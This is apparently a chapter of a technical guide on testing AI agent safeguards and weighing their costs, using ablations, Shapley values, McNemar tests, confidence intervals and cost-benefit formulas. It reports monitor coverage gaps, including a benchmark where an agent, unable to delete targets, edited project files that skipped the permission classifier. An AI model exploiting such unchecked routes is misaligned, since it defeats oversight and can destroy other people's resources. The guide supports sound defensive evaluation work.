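To measure what a safeguard adds, a builder compares two systems that are identical except for that safeguard, as Zhu and colleagues did for coding harnesses. The main difficulties are keeping everything else the same and choosing test cases like those the safeguard will handle in real use.

### Running the same cases with and without it

A basic test has six steps:

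1. Fix the rest of the system, including the agent's model and version, the harness, the other safeguards and the method of grading.
2. Collect dangerous and harmless cases that resemble the agent's real work. Set some of each aside until the safeguard's settings are final.
3. Run every case with the current stack, with the current stack plus the new safeguard, and with no safeguards at all. To test a safeguard already in use, remove it from the current stack instead of adding one.
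4. Repeat the runs, alternating between configurations so that an unannounced change in a hosted model affects all of them.
5. For each run, record whether harm occurred, which harmless actions the stack blocked, how much of the task the agent finished, how long it took and what it cost.
6. Compare the results case by case, then do so once more on the cases set aside.

The runs with no safeguards show which attacks work on this model and give a baseline for utility. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a study of guardrails for groups of agents, accepts a configuration only if its utility stays above the lower confidence limit for the unguarded system's utility. In that study, the attack success rate was 7.8% with guards on individual agents only, and adding checks on the content of messages between agents lowered it to 5.1%.

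*Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares several approval systems by swapping only the approval step of one harness. Some products are hard to separate from their harness. Auto mode, for example, runs inside Claude Code, so the researchers also installed their own approver there to compare the two within the same product.

Keeping the rest of the system fixed can be difficult. Bhowmik found that the agent's memory software wrote the current date into its prompts, and that memories built from the same conversation on different days matched on at most 47 of 150 turns. An earlier version of the test code also treated a failed call to a safeguard as an approval, so a safeguard could stop working without anyone noticing. The corrected code stops the run when a call fails, and a separate check confirms that each safeguard returned exactly one verdict per item.

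A test result for one model may not hold for another. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a simulated control room, a full set of guardrails cut attack success by 11 to 17 percentage points when GPT-5.4-mini ran the agents, but the guardrails didn't help with every model. One possible reason is that Claude Haiku 4.5 put more of its harmful output in free text, which the guardrails' classifier didn't check. A builder who changes the agent's model should repeat the test.

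### Deciding what "off" means

Switching off a safeguard leaves open what happens to the actions it would have judged. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied this in BARBICAN, their research group's gateway for screening an agent's tool calls. Its early stages settle the clear cases and send borderline ones to a classifier. In a test of 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, 7,453 reached the classifier, and 97% of those were attacks.

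| Change to the classifier | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Off, with its inputs allowed unless a later check blocks them | 674 |
| Off, with its inputs left unresolved, which usually means blocked | 135 |
| Off, with the gateway's own fallback, which blocks them all | 12 |
| On, but always returning "malicious" | 12 |
| On, but always returning "harmless" | 140 |

The classifier's apparent contribution varies 56-fold depending on what "off" means. The last two rows isolate the effect of its judgement because everything around it stays in place. Replacing its output with a constant "malicious" corrected 12 mistakes and caused none. The gateway's other rules allowed the classifier to release only 152 inputs, all attacks, so even a perfect classifier couldn't have done better than blocking everything that reached it. A stronger model in the same position correctly recognised 202 harmless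 inputs, but the gateway blocked them all anyway. The same model placed at an earlier stage changed 1,015 decisions and reduced both missed attacks and false positives.

A builder considering removing a safeguard should define "off" as what would happen after the removal. If the team would let the borderline inputs through, 674 is the relevant figure, even though most of it comes from losing the rule that blocks unresolved inputs. The constant verdicts are an easy extra check on whether a simple rule could replace the model.

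The BARBICAN result comes from one system, and the test involved classifying prompts without running an agent. In a simulated stack where the classifier received a more even mix of attacks and harmless inputs, removing it and fixing its verdict gave similar results. But the ambiguity is common. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defences. Evaluations of 16 measured contributions by removing or isolating parts, and only one fully explained what happened to the removed part's inputs.

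### Adding first, adding last and the average

A safeguard's contribution also depends on which others are already running. In an invented example, a rule layer and two judges check 100 dangerous actions. Alone, the rule layer catches 60 and each judge catches 80. The rule layer and either judge together catch 92, the two judges together catch 86, and all three catch 95.

| Safeguard | New catches if added first | New catches if added last | Average over all orders |
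|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 60 | 9 | 27 |
| Judge A | 80 | 3 | 34 |
| Judge B | 80 | 3 | 34 |

The last column is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Three safeguards can go in six orders. The rule layer comes first in two of them and adds 60, comes second in two and adds 12, and comes last in two and adds 9. The average is (2 × 60 + 2 × 12 + 2 × 9) ÷ 6, or 27. For n safeguards, the general formula is:

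Shapley value of i = sum over every set S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

In this formula, v is the number of catches, |S| is the number of safeguards in S, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the safeguards in S come before i. *Compositional RL* (2026), which applies the method to teams of language models, lists four properties that no other method has in combination. The shares add up to the total (27 + 34 + 34 = 95), interchangeable safeguards get equal shares, a safeguard that never changes the result gets nothing, and when two scores are added together, each safeguard's shares are added too.

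Most builders should use the value of adding the candidate to their existing stack, or the loss from removing one safeguard, instead of the Shapley average. Here, dropping a judge loses three catches and dropping the rule layer loses nine, so someone who has to drop one of the three safeguards should drop a judge. The Shapley values would suggest dropping the rule layer, because they give each judge credit for orders in which the other judge is absent. They are more useful for dividing credit or a budget, or when nobody yet knows which safeguards the final system will have.

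Removing one safeguard at a time can understate the value of safeguards that overlap. Each judge looks nearly redundant when removed alone, but removing both loses 35 catches, rather than the six that the separate tests would suggest, because either judge alone makes most of those catches. The builder therefore has to test again after every removal.

Exact Shapley values require testing every combination of safeguards, which means eight configurations for three safeguards and 32 for five. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components meant to improve an agent's performance. It found 183 violations of diminishing returns, in which a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller one, so picking the best next component at each step was unreliable. If any safeguard can block an action, the number of catches on a fixed set of actions can't violate diminishing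 returns. Utility still can, and so can the number of catches when safeguards alter one another's inputs. *llmSHAP* (2025) reports that some of the Shapley value's guarantees can fail when a model's output varies between runs.

### Counting the cases that change

When both configurations face the same cases, the useful information is in the cases whose result changes. Let b be the number that end safely only without the new safeguard, and c the number that end safely only with it. McNemar's test, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) sets it out, uses this statistic:

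χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

If the safeguard made no difference, a changed case would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. When few cases change, an exact version of the test calculates the probability by treating each changed case as a fair coin toss. In Bhowmik's test of the reranker, four questions went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 75% of the time.

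A builder doesn't need the test when replaying a fixed record of actions through a stack in which any safeguard can block an action. The new safeguard can't undo an old catch there, so a single new catch proves that it adds something, leaving only the question of how much. With a live agent, results also vary for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) measures this noise by running an unchanged version of Claude Code three times on the same 45 tasks. Other settings, including a version a year older, came within one task of the control runs' pass counts.

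Repeated runs reduce noise but don't add new cases. Bhowmik ran each question three times and took the majority result, so that each question counted once. Nearly identical prompts shouldn't be counted as independent cases either. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş removed BARBICAN's memory of known attacks, 258 decisions got worse and 206 got better, which looks significant (p = 0.018). After they grouped nearly identical prompts, p rose to 0.09.

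The number of cases a test needs depends on the size of the difference and on how many results change. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that, for yes-or-no results, comes to:

cases needed = 7.84 × (share of cases that change − difference²) ÷ difference²

Suppose a safeguard lowers the miss rate from 17% to 12%, with 10% of dangerous cases improving and 5% getting worse. A test that runs the same dangerous cases with and without the safeguard needs about 460 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using different cases for each configuration would raise that to about 770 per configuration.

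Standard calculators can lead users to underestimate how many cases they need. In Kotawala's example, which needed 1,028 cases, three of five common formulas and tools led to an answer of 515 when the user applied a natural-looking correction for pairing, because that correction leaves out half of the variance.

### What 52 cases and zero successes allow

For auto mode's 17% miss rate (nine misses in 52 real cases), the familiar error bar, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from 7% to 28%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such error bars are too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 cases, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

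[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 9 of 52 cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 9% to 30%. Narrowing it to about five points either side would take roughly 220 cases.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for how Anthropic chose and used the cases. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. It also used them to tune the fast filter and to compare designs, including which parts of the conversation to show the classifier. The 17% miss rate was therefore not measured on held-out cases, and the rate on new cases of the same kind could be higher.

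Zero successes need particular care, because the familiar error bar shrinks to nothing. In Trajectory Labs' test, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against each Claude model in auto mode. The highest success rate r that would still produce no successes 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

If the 720 attempts were independent, r would be about 0.4%. But they were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and repeated runs of the same attack tend to have the same result. If all ten runs of a scenario always did, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and r would be about 4%.

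A limit of 0.4% is reasonable for the average success rate on those same 72 scenarios if the repeated runs vary independently. For new attacks of the same kind, the limit is between 0.4% and 4%, depending on how strongly the repeated runs agree. Neither figure applies to attacks of a different kind.

Even if auto mode stopped the two or so attacks that succeeded without it and let no others through, an exact McNemar test would give p = 0.5, which is too high to show that it helped.

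### Actions the safeguard never sees

Ji and colleagues tested auto mode in April 2026 with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests, and measured a miss rate of 81%. The requests involve deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services or deleting stored files. Each environment contains some targets the user has authorised and others that look similar but belong to someone else or to another ticket. The wording ranges from naming one job to remarking that a stale job "could use attention". A fixed rule determined which targets were authorised, and a model judged whether each action stayed within that limit. The model's judgments were checked against a human's on 50 actions.

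The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were dangerous:

| Dangerous actions | Number | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

AmPermBench keeps its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder, where auto mode allows edits without calling the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list instead. The general relation is:

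overall miss rate = share never checked + share checked × miss rate on checked actions

Here that is 36% + 64% × 70.3%, or 81%. A perfect classifier would still have missed 36% of the dangerous actions.

This coverage gap explains only part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. If the classifier had missed 17% of the actions it judged, the overall miss rate would have been 47%. The rest comes from harder cases and other differences between the two tests. As with safeguards, the size of each contribution depends on which is counted first. Starting from 17%, counting coverage first adds 30 points, and these differences add the other 34. If these differences are counted first, they add 53 points and coverage adds 11.

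The classifier has no access to tool output, so it often lacks the information to identify whose job the agent is about to cancel. This is probably a bigger problem than vague wording, since the miss rate was 81% when the request was explicit and 88% when it was vaguest, but 73% at one level in between. Ji and colleagues point out that the classifier tends to catch commands with many targets and miss precise commands aimed at one wrong target.

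In other projects, the importance of the coverage gap depends on what the files control. Editing a list of stored files usually deletes nothing, but editing a file that defines live servers could do real damage once another program applies the change. A builder can find such gaps by logging every action that skips a safeguard and including those actions in the test.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests with permission checks bypassed. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely (29.7%) without auto mode and 42 (32.8%) with it. All of the net gain came from restarting services. They don't report how many tasks changed in each direction, but the totals for the four kinds of work limit the possibilities. In the case most favourable to auto mode, five tasks improved and one got worse, which gives p = 0.22. One run per request was too few to show whether auto mode helped on this benchmark.

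### Evidence from live use

Test cases can't fully reproduce ordinary traffic, so a builder can first run a new safeguard silently, recording its verdicts on real actions without blocking any. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes such a trial of a monitor that checks a production agent for fabricated output. On the first day, a rule against repeated text fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The false alarm would have recurred daily, but the team fixed it that day, and the monitor raised no alarms in the next 26 days. Even with that record, the chance of an alarm on any given day could be as high as 11%.

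A larger silent trial gives a better estimate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a system for detecting dangerous requests would have refused 0.05% of queries. Its first stage, which uses little compute, sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. That figure also helps predict running costs.

The most useful records are the actions that the silent safeguard flags and the existing stack allows. Reviewers can label these as new catches or new false positives if the team has decided beforehand whether a referral to a human counts as a catch. Misses are harder to find. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged actions will probably contain none, so the team still needs to test the safeguard on known dangerous cases. A silent trial also can't show how the agent responds to a refusal or how users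 change their behaviour.

Comparing people who chose different settings is much weaker evidence. Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, but users had picked their own mode, and the data came only from accounts that had agreed to share it. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded, so nobody else can calculate a confidence interval.

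The flagging rates are unknown, and if the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often, that difference could account for the whole gap. Auto-mode sessions may run longer, which would give them more chances to trigger a flag. Anthropic found the gap at every level of severity, but a difference in flagging could also affect every level.

Random assignment removes self-selection. The builder gives the safeguard to a randomly chosen group of users and compares all of their sessions, flagged or not, with everyone else's. Assigning users works better than assigning sessions, because users who get used to a safeguard may also work differently when it is off. A builder that doesn't want to withhold protection for long can roll the safeguard out to everyone in stages, in random order.

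Such trials must be large when the harm is rare. If serious harm occurs in one session in 1,000 and the safeguard halves that rate, the trial needs about 47,000 sessions in each group, and more if many sessions come from the same people. A much smaller trial could measure common outcomes, such as how much work people delegate and which other checks they switch off.

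## Weighing costs against benefits

A new safeguard is worth adding if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of its false positives and upkeep. To compare the two, a builder has to express both in the same unit, usually dollars per month.

### The value formula

value = N·π·m·c·L − N·(1 − π)·f·F − K

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Actions the agents take in a month |
| π | Base rate of dangerous actions |
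| m | Joint miss rate of the existing stack |
| c | Conditional catch rate of the new safeguard |
| L | Average loss when a dangerous action gets through |
| f | Share of harmless actions that only the new safeguard blocks |
| F | Average cost of a false positive |
| K | Monthly running cost, including a share of the cost of building it |

The agents attempt N·π dangerous actions. The existing safeguards miss a share m of these, the new safeguard catches a share c of those misses, and each catch saves L. The other two terms subtract the costs of the extra false positives and of running the new safeguard.

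Setting the value to zero and solving for π gives the base rate at which the safeguard just pays for itself:

break-even base rate = (f·F + K/N) ÷ (m·c·L + f·F)

### A worked example

The inputs in this example are invented, except for the catch counts, which come from Yang's test of agent actions. A company's agents take a million actions a month, of which ten are dangerous, and each dangerous action that gets through costs $20,000 on average. One judge, Opus, already checks every action, and it missed 59 of 560 dangerous actions in the test. At that rate, about one a month gets through, for an expected monthly loss of about $21,000.

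The company could add a second judge, Haiku, which catches 30 of Opus's 59 misses, or a rule layer, which catches 52. Suppose each would cost $2,000 a month to run and would block another 0.4% of harmless actions, or about 4,000 a month.

| | Haiku | Rule layer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra catches per month | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Loss prevented | $10,700 | $18,600 |
| Value at $1 per false positive | +$4,700 | +$12,600 |
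| Value at $5 per false positive | −$11,300 | −$3,400 |
| Break-even base rate at $1 | 5.6 per million | 3.2 per million |
| Break-even base rate at $5 | 20.5 per million | 11.8 per million |

If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, $1 pays for 36 seconds of it and $5 for three minutes. A false block may cost only a few cents when the agent recovers with a single retry, as Anthropic says it usually does. A false block that stops an overnight job could cost hundreds of dollars, so a few of these can account for most of the average cost.

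At $5 per false positive, the safeguard would lose money even with a perfect catch rate. It could prevent at most $21,000 of losses a month, while its false positives and upkeep would cost $22,000. To avoid that loss, the company would have to reduce the false positives.

The 0.4% may also be too optimistic. In Yang's test, Opus wrongly flagged 16 of 379 harmless actions and Haiku 18, so adding Haiku would have produced between two and 18 new false positives (0.5% to 4.7%), depending on how many actions both flagged. If each false positive costs $1, Haiku would be worth between +$3,400 and −$38,800 a month. Some of Yang's harmless cases were deliberately hard, so ordinary traffic might produce fewer false positives. But another judge, Sonnet, went from six false positives to 76 when Yang collected its verdicts again under different conditions, even though the recorded model version was the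 same, so builders should measure f in their own setup.

The result is just as sensitive to the base rate:

| Dangerous actions per million | Haiku at $1 | Haiku at $5 | Rule layer at $1 | Rule layer at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$4,900 | −$20,900 | −$4,100 | −$20,100 |
| 10 | +$4,700 | −$11,300 | +$12,600 | −$3,400 |
| 100 | +$101,100 | +$85,100 | +$179,700 | +$163,700 |

Multiplying the average loss by ten has almost the same effect as multiplying the base rate by ten, because the benefit depends on their product. The number of actions also matters, because the running cost is the same however few actions the agents take. At $1 per false positive, Haiku's benefit exceeds its cost only above about 300,000 actions a month.

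Each addition looks worthwhile on its own at $1, but the company shouldn't buy both. Opus and the rule layer together miss seven of the 560 dangerous actions, and two of those also got past every other judge that Yang tested. Haiku could therefore catch at most five more, worth about $1,800 a month, which is less than its running cost. *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) calls two safeguards "conflicting" when the pair is worth less than the better one alone. In its model of a firewall and an intrusion detector, the conflict comes from poor settings and disappears when the company configures both optimally.

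### How many false positives a catch is worth

Some losses are hard to price. A team may have no idea what a leaked customer list would cost, but still be able to say how many needless interruptions it would accept to prevent the leak. Medical researchers use decision curve analysis for a similar problem. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give its central formula, which in the terms used here is:

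net benefit = catch rate × π − false-positive rate × (1 − π) × w

The weight w is the harm of one false positive as a fraction of the benefit of one catch. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer accepts nine needless biopsies per cancer, so w is 1/9. In the guide's invented example, 10% of the men have an aggressive cancer, and a test finds 40% of these cancers while wrongly flagging 10% of the other men. The net benefit is 0.04 − (0.09 × 1/9), or 0.03, which is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men with no needless biopsies.

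For an agent, w is F/L. Dividing the value formula by N·L gives the added safeguard's net benefit minus its running cost measured in catches. With a loss of $20,000 and a cost of $5 per false positive, the company should accept up to 4,000 false positives per catch. Haiku produces about 7,500 and the rule layer about 4,300, so both exceed that limit even before running costs. At $1 per false positive, the limit is 20,000, and both are below it.

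The same two costs determine when a classifier should block an action. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the threshold probability for treating a patient, which for an agent becomes F ÷ (F + L). With F at $5 and L at $20,000, the classifier should block any action with more than about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being dangerous. A judge that blocks only actions it rates as more than 50% likely to be dangerous would be far too lenient for these costs.

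A company can also use this exchange rate to decide whether to keep auto mode's reasoning stage. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the stage avoids roughly 7,800 false blocks for each extra dangerous action it lets through. A company that would accept only 4,000 false blocks to catch one dangerous action should keep the stage, while one that would accept 20,000 would do better with the fast filter alone. If one action in 100,000 is dangerous, the stage avoids about 78,000 false blocks per extra miss, and both companies should keep it.

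People rarely agree on one exchange rate, so Vickers and colleagues recommend calculating the net benefit across the range that reasonable people might choose. If one option is best throughout that range, it is the right choice whichever value of w in the range is correct. They also argue that a decision-maker should usually take the option with the highest expected value, even if its advantage isn't statistically significant. For example, someone hurrying home should take a bus that has averaged 30 minutes over one that has averaged 35, even if they have timed only a few trips. This rule works less well for safeguards, because adding one costs money, which is wasted if the safeguard turns out not to help. Confidence intervals are still useful for deciding whether to run a larger test first.

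### Break-even analysis when the base rate is unknown

Nobody knows how often terrorists will try to hijack an airliner, so Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, calculated how often attacks would have to occur for three security measures to be worth their cost. They considered a repeat of the 11 September 2001 attacks, with a loss of $50 billion, and estimated that the other layers of security would stop 93% of attempts.

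| Measure | Annual cost | Chance of stopping a hijacking that reaches it | Added risk reduction | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second barrier at the cockpit | $13.5 million | 75% | 5 points | One every 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 25% | 2 points | One every 45 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 10% | 1 point | 2.4 a year |

The second barrier protects the cockpit while its main door is open. Stewart and Mueller assumed that air marshals would stop nearly every hijacking on flights they were on, but would be on only 10% of targeted flights. Other layers had already stopped most attempts, so the marshals' added risk reduction was small. The best estimate was 0.6 points before rounding, which would raise the break-even rate to about four attacks a year.

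The individual stopping rates are rough assumptions, and multiplying them assumes that the layers fail independently, which Stewart and Mueller acknowledge may be wrong. But the conclusion about air marshals holds even if the estimates are far off. If the loss and the risk reduction were both twice as large, there would still have to be more than one attack every two years for air marshals to be worth their cost.

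A team building an agent can use the same approach and may have better data. The benefit depends on N·π·m, the number of dangerous actions that currently get through. The team can estimate this number from its incident record without knowing the base rate. At $1 per false positive, Haiku breaks even at about seven such incidents a year and the rule layer at about four. If the team had no incidents in a year, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below three a year and could do without either safeguard.

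Using past incidents to estimate a safeguard's benefit works only if the team notices its incidents. A deleted production database is hard to miss, but a stolen password may go unnoticed for months. The estimate also assumes that next year's agents will do similar work, with similar access.

### How much to spend in total

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a company should spend on protecting a set of information. In the model, each additional dollar reduces the probability of a breach by less than the one before. The company should stop when another dollar of spending would prevent only a dollar of expected loss.

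In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, a company faces an expected loss of $400,000, and its best investment is $100,000, which halves that loss. The company should accept the remaining $200,000 because reducing it further would cost more than it saved. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of curves relating spending to breach probability, the best investment never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the initial expected loss.

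The 37% limit is a poor guide to whether to buy a single safeguard, because its proof assumes that spending can rise smoothly with no fixed costs, while a company usually has to buy a whole safeguard or none. In the worked example, the limit is about $7,800 a month, which is 37% of the $21,000 that Opus lets through. If the rule layer cost $10,000 a month, including the cost of false positives, it would exceed the limit but still prevent $18,600 of losses. Other curves can also justify spending up to 100% of the expected loss.

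Gordon and Loeb also found that, in one of their two families of curves, the most vulnerable systems aren't worth protecting because each dollar barely lowers their risk. In one of their examples, investment is worthwhile only when the chance that an attack succeeds is between about 10% and 70%. An agent that reads any web page and holds dozens of passwords might be above that range. Taking away the passwords would then make more sense than buying another filter.

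### Rare catastrophes and the case for precaution

An average loss of $20,000 can come from very different risks. Suppose 99 of every 100 dangerous actions that get through cost $2,000 each, and the remaining one costs $1.8 million. If about 13 get through each year, a year's record has an 88% chance of containing none of the expensive ones. A team that relied on such a record would estimate the average loss at $2,000 and reject both Haiku and the rule layer.

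It is better to estimate the loss for each type of danger separately and multiply it by the safeguard's catch rate for that type. A rule layer that catches 88% of Opus's misses overall is worth far less if it doesn't catch the command that costs $1.8 million.

Some losses are so large that expected value may be the wrong guide. A company that goes bankrupt can't make up the loss with later savings. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model for this reason, and Stewart and Mueller note that governments and large corporations can absorb losses that would ruin others. Someone who favours precaution could add that false positives do limited, visible harm, while the worst loss has no clear limit and the estimates of its probability are rough. On this view, a builder should add the safeguard even when the formula gives a negative value.

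A builder can justify paying more than the expected loss as a precaution, but should say how much more. At $5 per false positive, adding Haiku makes sense only if the company treats each miss as costing at least $41,000 instead of $20,000. The figure for the rule layer is $23,700, which a cautious company could easily accept. Without such a number, precaution could justify any proposed safeguard, including ones that use up reviewers' attention or lead users to switch off protection.

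The risk of catastrophe is a better reason to limit what an agent can destroy than to add another filter, because filters make a catastrophe less likely without making it smaller. Suppose that 1% of dangerous actions would bankrupt the company if they got through. With Opus alone, the chance of bankruptcy is about 12% in a year. Adding Haiku lowers it to 6%, and adding the rule layer instead lowers it to 1.5%, which is still 14% over ten years. If the danger is that the agent deletes the company's data, a working backup that the agent can't reach removes most of that risk, even if every filter fails.

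### Attackers who respond to the safeguard

So far the calculation has treated the number of dangerous actions as fixed. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005) models hackers who respond to a company's defences. In this model, an intrusion detector can leave the company worse off if its detection rate is too low. In the related model by Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, the detection rate has to be at least the hacker's gain from an undetected intrusion divided by the penalty for getting caught.

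In these models, the detector only raises alarms, and staff decide which users to investigate. Suppose an investigation costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, and the detector flags half of all intrusions and 10% of legitimate use. The models predict that 10% of users will hack without the detector. With it, the share falls to about 2% if the penalty is at least twice the hacker's gain, but rises to about 17% if the penalty is smaller. Investigating every alarm is then not enough to deter hackers, and staff have less reason to check users who set off no alarm, so hacking increases until checking those users is worthwhile.

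The result doesn't apply to accidents, because an overeager agent doesn't weigh its gain against a penalty. A filter that blocks actions can also prevent harm without deterring anyone. People who plant instructions on web pages seldom face a penalty, so a builder can't count on alarms to discourage them. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan also found that a company never loses from using a detector if it configures the detector optimally for the hackers it faces.

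The simplest way to account for such responses is to use the base rate and catch rate expected after attackers adapt. If half of the dangerous actions come from attackers who learn to avoid every rule, the rule layer would prevent $9,300 of losses a month. Its value at $1 per false positive would fall from $12,600 to $3,300. Users may also respond by giving the agent more work or more access.

### Costs that fall on different people

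The formula counts all costs and benefits, whoever they fall on, but the person choosing the safeguard may see only some of them. A security team that pays the running cost and is responsible for incidents would value Haiku at +$8,700 a month. If false positives cost $5 each, developers would lose $20,000 worth of time, none of which appears in the team's budget.

The opposite bias is also possible. If customers bear 80% of the losses when an agent leaks their data, the company's own loss is $4,000 per incident. At $1 per false positive, the rule layer would then cost the company $2,300 a month more than it saved, even though it would be worth $12,600 to the company and its customers together. Contracts or legal liability that make the company pay for customers' losses would remove this difference.

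Budgets can omit costs in the same way. The government's budget for air marshals was $950 million, but Stewart and Mueller put the total cost at $1.2 billion because airlines must give the marshals free seats. They note that the airlines may have exaggerated the value of those seats. Listing each cost next to whoever pays it makes such omissions easier to spot and shows who has a reason to exaggerate.

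### Other uses of the money

A safeguard with a positive value can still be a bad purchase if the same money would achieve more elsewhere. Here are some alternatives for the company in the example:

- Backups and undo reduce the loss from half of the misses from $20,000 to $2,000, at a cost of $1,000 a month.
- Narrower permissions prevent 40% of dangerous actions. They cost $1,000 a month to maintain and wrongly refuse 200 legitimate requests.
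- A better version of Opus misses 42% fewer dangerous actions, like auto mode's classifier after Apollo's tests. It costs $2,000 a month and adds no false positives.
- Haiku checks only the riskiest 5% of actions, which contain 80% of the dangerous ones it would have caught. Its running cost and false-positive rate stay the same.

Apart from the 42%, all of these figures are invented.

| Option | Loss prevented per month | Value at $1 per false positive | Value at $5 |
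|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | $18,600 | +$12,600 | −$3,400 |
| Backups and undo | $9,500 | +$8,500 | +$8,500 |
| Narrower permissions | $8,400 | +$7,200 | +$6,400 |
| Better version of Opus | $8,800 | +$6,800 | +$6,800 |
| Haiku on the riskiest 5% | $8,600 | +$6,400 | +$5,600 |
| Haiku on all actions | $10,700 | +$4,700 | −$11,300 |

The rule layer is the best choice when false positives cost $1 and one of the worst when they cost $5. Backups prevent only about half as much loss as the rule layer, but they don't block anything, so their value is the same in both columns. Limiting Haiku to the riskiest actions loses a fifth of its catches but avoids 95% of its false positives. Haiku may wrongly block risky-looking actions more often than average, but at $5 per false positive, it would still pay for itself as long as it wrongly blocked fewer than 2.6% of them.

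Each option protects against different harms. A backup can restore a deleted database but can't make a leaked password secret again, and it doesn't help if the agent can delete the backup too. Auto mode already relies on undo instead of the classifier for edits to project files.

The values in the table can't be added together, because each safeguard the company buys leaves less loss for the others to prevent. After the company adds the rule layer, only about $2,500 of expected loss remains each month. The backups would then save about $1,100, barely more than they cost. The company should pick the best option, recalculate the values of the rest, and repeat until no remaining option has a positive value.

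### When to remove a safeguard

The same formula applies to an existing safeguard, with m now the miss rate of the stack without it. The cost of building the safeguard no longer counts, because removing it won't bring the money back, so a safeguard that wasn't worth building may still be worth keeping.

A safeguard's value can fall when a newer model attempts fewer dangerous actions or another safeguard catches the same ones. If the company was already running Haiku when it added the rule layer, it should remove Haiku, because catching the actions that the rules miss is worth less than Haiku costs to run.

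A low number of catches is a useful warning sign, provided the team counts only those that the rest of the stack would have missed. At $1 per false positive, a safeguard with the example's costs has to make 0.3 such catches a month to pay for itself. Haiku is expected to make 0.54, but it still has about a one in five chance of making none in three months. After ten months with no such catches, the team could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.3 and remove the safeguard. At $5 per false positive, the safeguard has to make 1.1 catches a month, and just under three months without any would be enough to justify removing it.

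This test fails for a safeguard that protects against rare catastrophes. If each catch prevents a $2 million loss, one catch every 28 years justifies a cost of $6,000 a month, so ten months without a catch are almost no evidence that the safeguard isn't worth its cost. The team has to run the safeguard on known dangerous cases instead. A lack of catches can also mean that the safeguard deters attackers, who might return if they learned it was gone.

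A safeguard can be removed in part. Stewart and Mueller examined a plan to install the second cockpit barriers, double the budget for armed pilots and cut spending on air marshals by 75%. They estimated that the plan would reduce the risk of a successful hijacking by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 5.9 if the air marshals kept their full budget. The $900 million a year cut from air marshals would be worth spending only if there were at least 18 attacks a year. According to Ohio State University's Mershon Center, Stewart and Mueller concluded in a later book that shifting money from weak, expensive measures to better ones could provide the same safety at far lower cost.

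A cautious way to remove a safeguard from an agent is to keep it running for a while without letting it intervene, as in a trial before launch, so that the team can quickly let it intervene again if needed. False positives immediately stop disrupting the agent's work, but the team still pays to run the safeguard. Teams should try this only where the damage from a miss would be tolerable, and should recalculate before giving the agent access to anything more valuable.
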